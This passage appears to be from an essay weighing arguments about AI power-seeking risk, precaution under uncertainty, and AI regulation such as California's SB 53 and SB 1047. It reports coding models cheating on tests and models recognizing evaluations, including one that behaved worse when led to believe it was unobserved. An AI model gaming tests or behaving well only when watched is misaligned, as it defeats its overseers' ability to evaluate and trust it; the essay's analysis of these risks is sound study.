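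Other objections concern the choice of a stadium. People already know how to build one, so developers could assemble the AI from smaller systems tested separately, or train it in an accurate simulation. Both methods might fail for a task that no human understands. The project also has a completion date, unlike an open-ended goal such as maximizing the stadium's income.

The author accepts that a stadium builder under attack would have to deal with threats, though it could fight off hackers without resisting its legitimate owners. The author also considers whether sufficiently capable systems acquire the general habits of goal-directed agents, even habits their own tasks don't require. Coding models offer some evidence against this. They sometimes cheat on tests, but they could also make their work easier by persuading users to ask for simpler programs, and the author had never seen one try.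 This is one user's experience, but it suggests a useful test. If goal-directedness generalizes broadly, models that cheat should also find other ways to make success easier.

### Deciding without proof

Ignorance can be a good reason for caution even when it isn't evidence of danger. Someone who can't tell whether a mushroom is poisonous should not eat it, although not knowing doesn't make it more likely to be poisonous. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues that some arguments from ignorance are sound even when we could not expect to know the truth, and that theories concerned only with evidence cannot explain why.

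Action can be reasonable without proof. Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 units of damage and a precaution would halve its probability. If the disaster is certain without the precaution, the precaution is worth up to 500 units. If its probability is 2%, the precaution is still worth up to 10, but at 0.01% it is worth only 0.05. Rejecting the necessity claim therefore lowers the precaution's value by an amount that depends on how probable the disaster still is. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

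The calculation justifies acting on a danger only if there is some positive reason for the probability assigned to it. If it were enough that nobody had ruled the danger out, someone could oppose a delay to AI by imagining a plague that only faster progress would cure. Thorstad thinks the existing arguments for existential risk from AI are too weak to justify the attention governments give it. He adds that the money and effort spent on it could go to poverty, global health or climate change instead.

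Amodei thinks a credible risk is enough reason for his own company, Anthropic, to accept significant costs, but he is more cautious about laws because they impose costs on people who don't believe in the risk. He worries that badly designed rules would waste effort and provoke a backlash. He therefore favours starting with laws that require AI companies to disclose their safety practices, such as California's SB 53, and adding stronger rules if stronger evidence appears. Critics who are more worried about the risk agree that disclosure is a reasonable start, but fear that governments and companies will stop there. One complained that Anthropic had used similar reasoning against other modest proposals, including SB 1047, an earlier California bill.

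Waiting for stronger evidence works only if that evidence is likely to appear in time. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested, and that a test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal activity to make it believe it wasn't being tested. This weakens the argument that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong, which is itself an argument from ignorance. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and safe models always pass the tests. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 1%. If they catch only 20%, because dangerous models usually notice the test and behave well, a pass lowers it only to about 8%.
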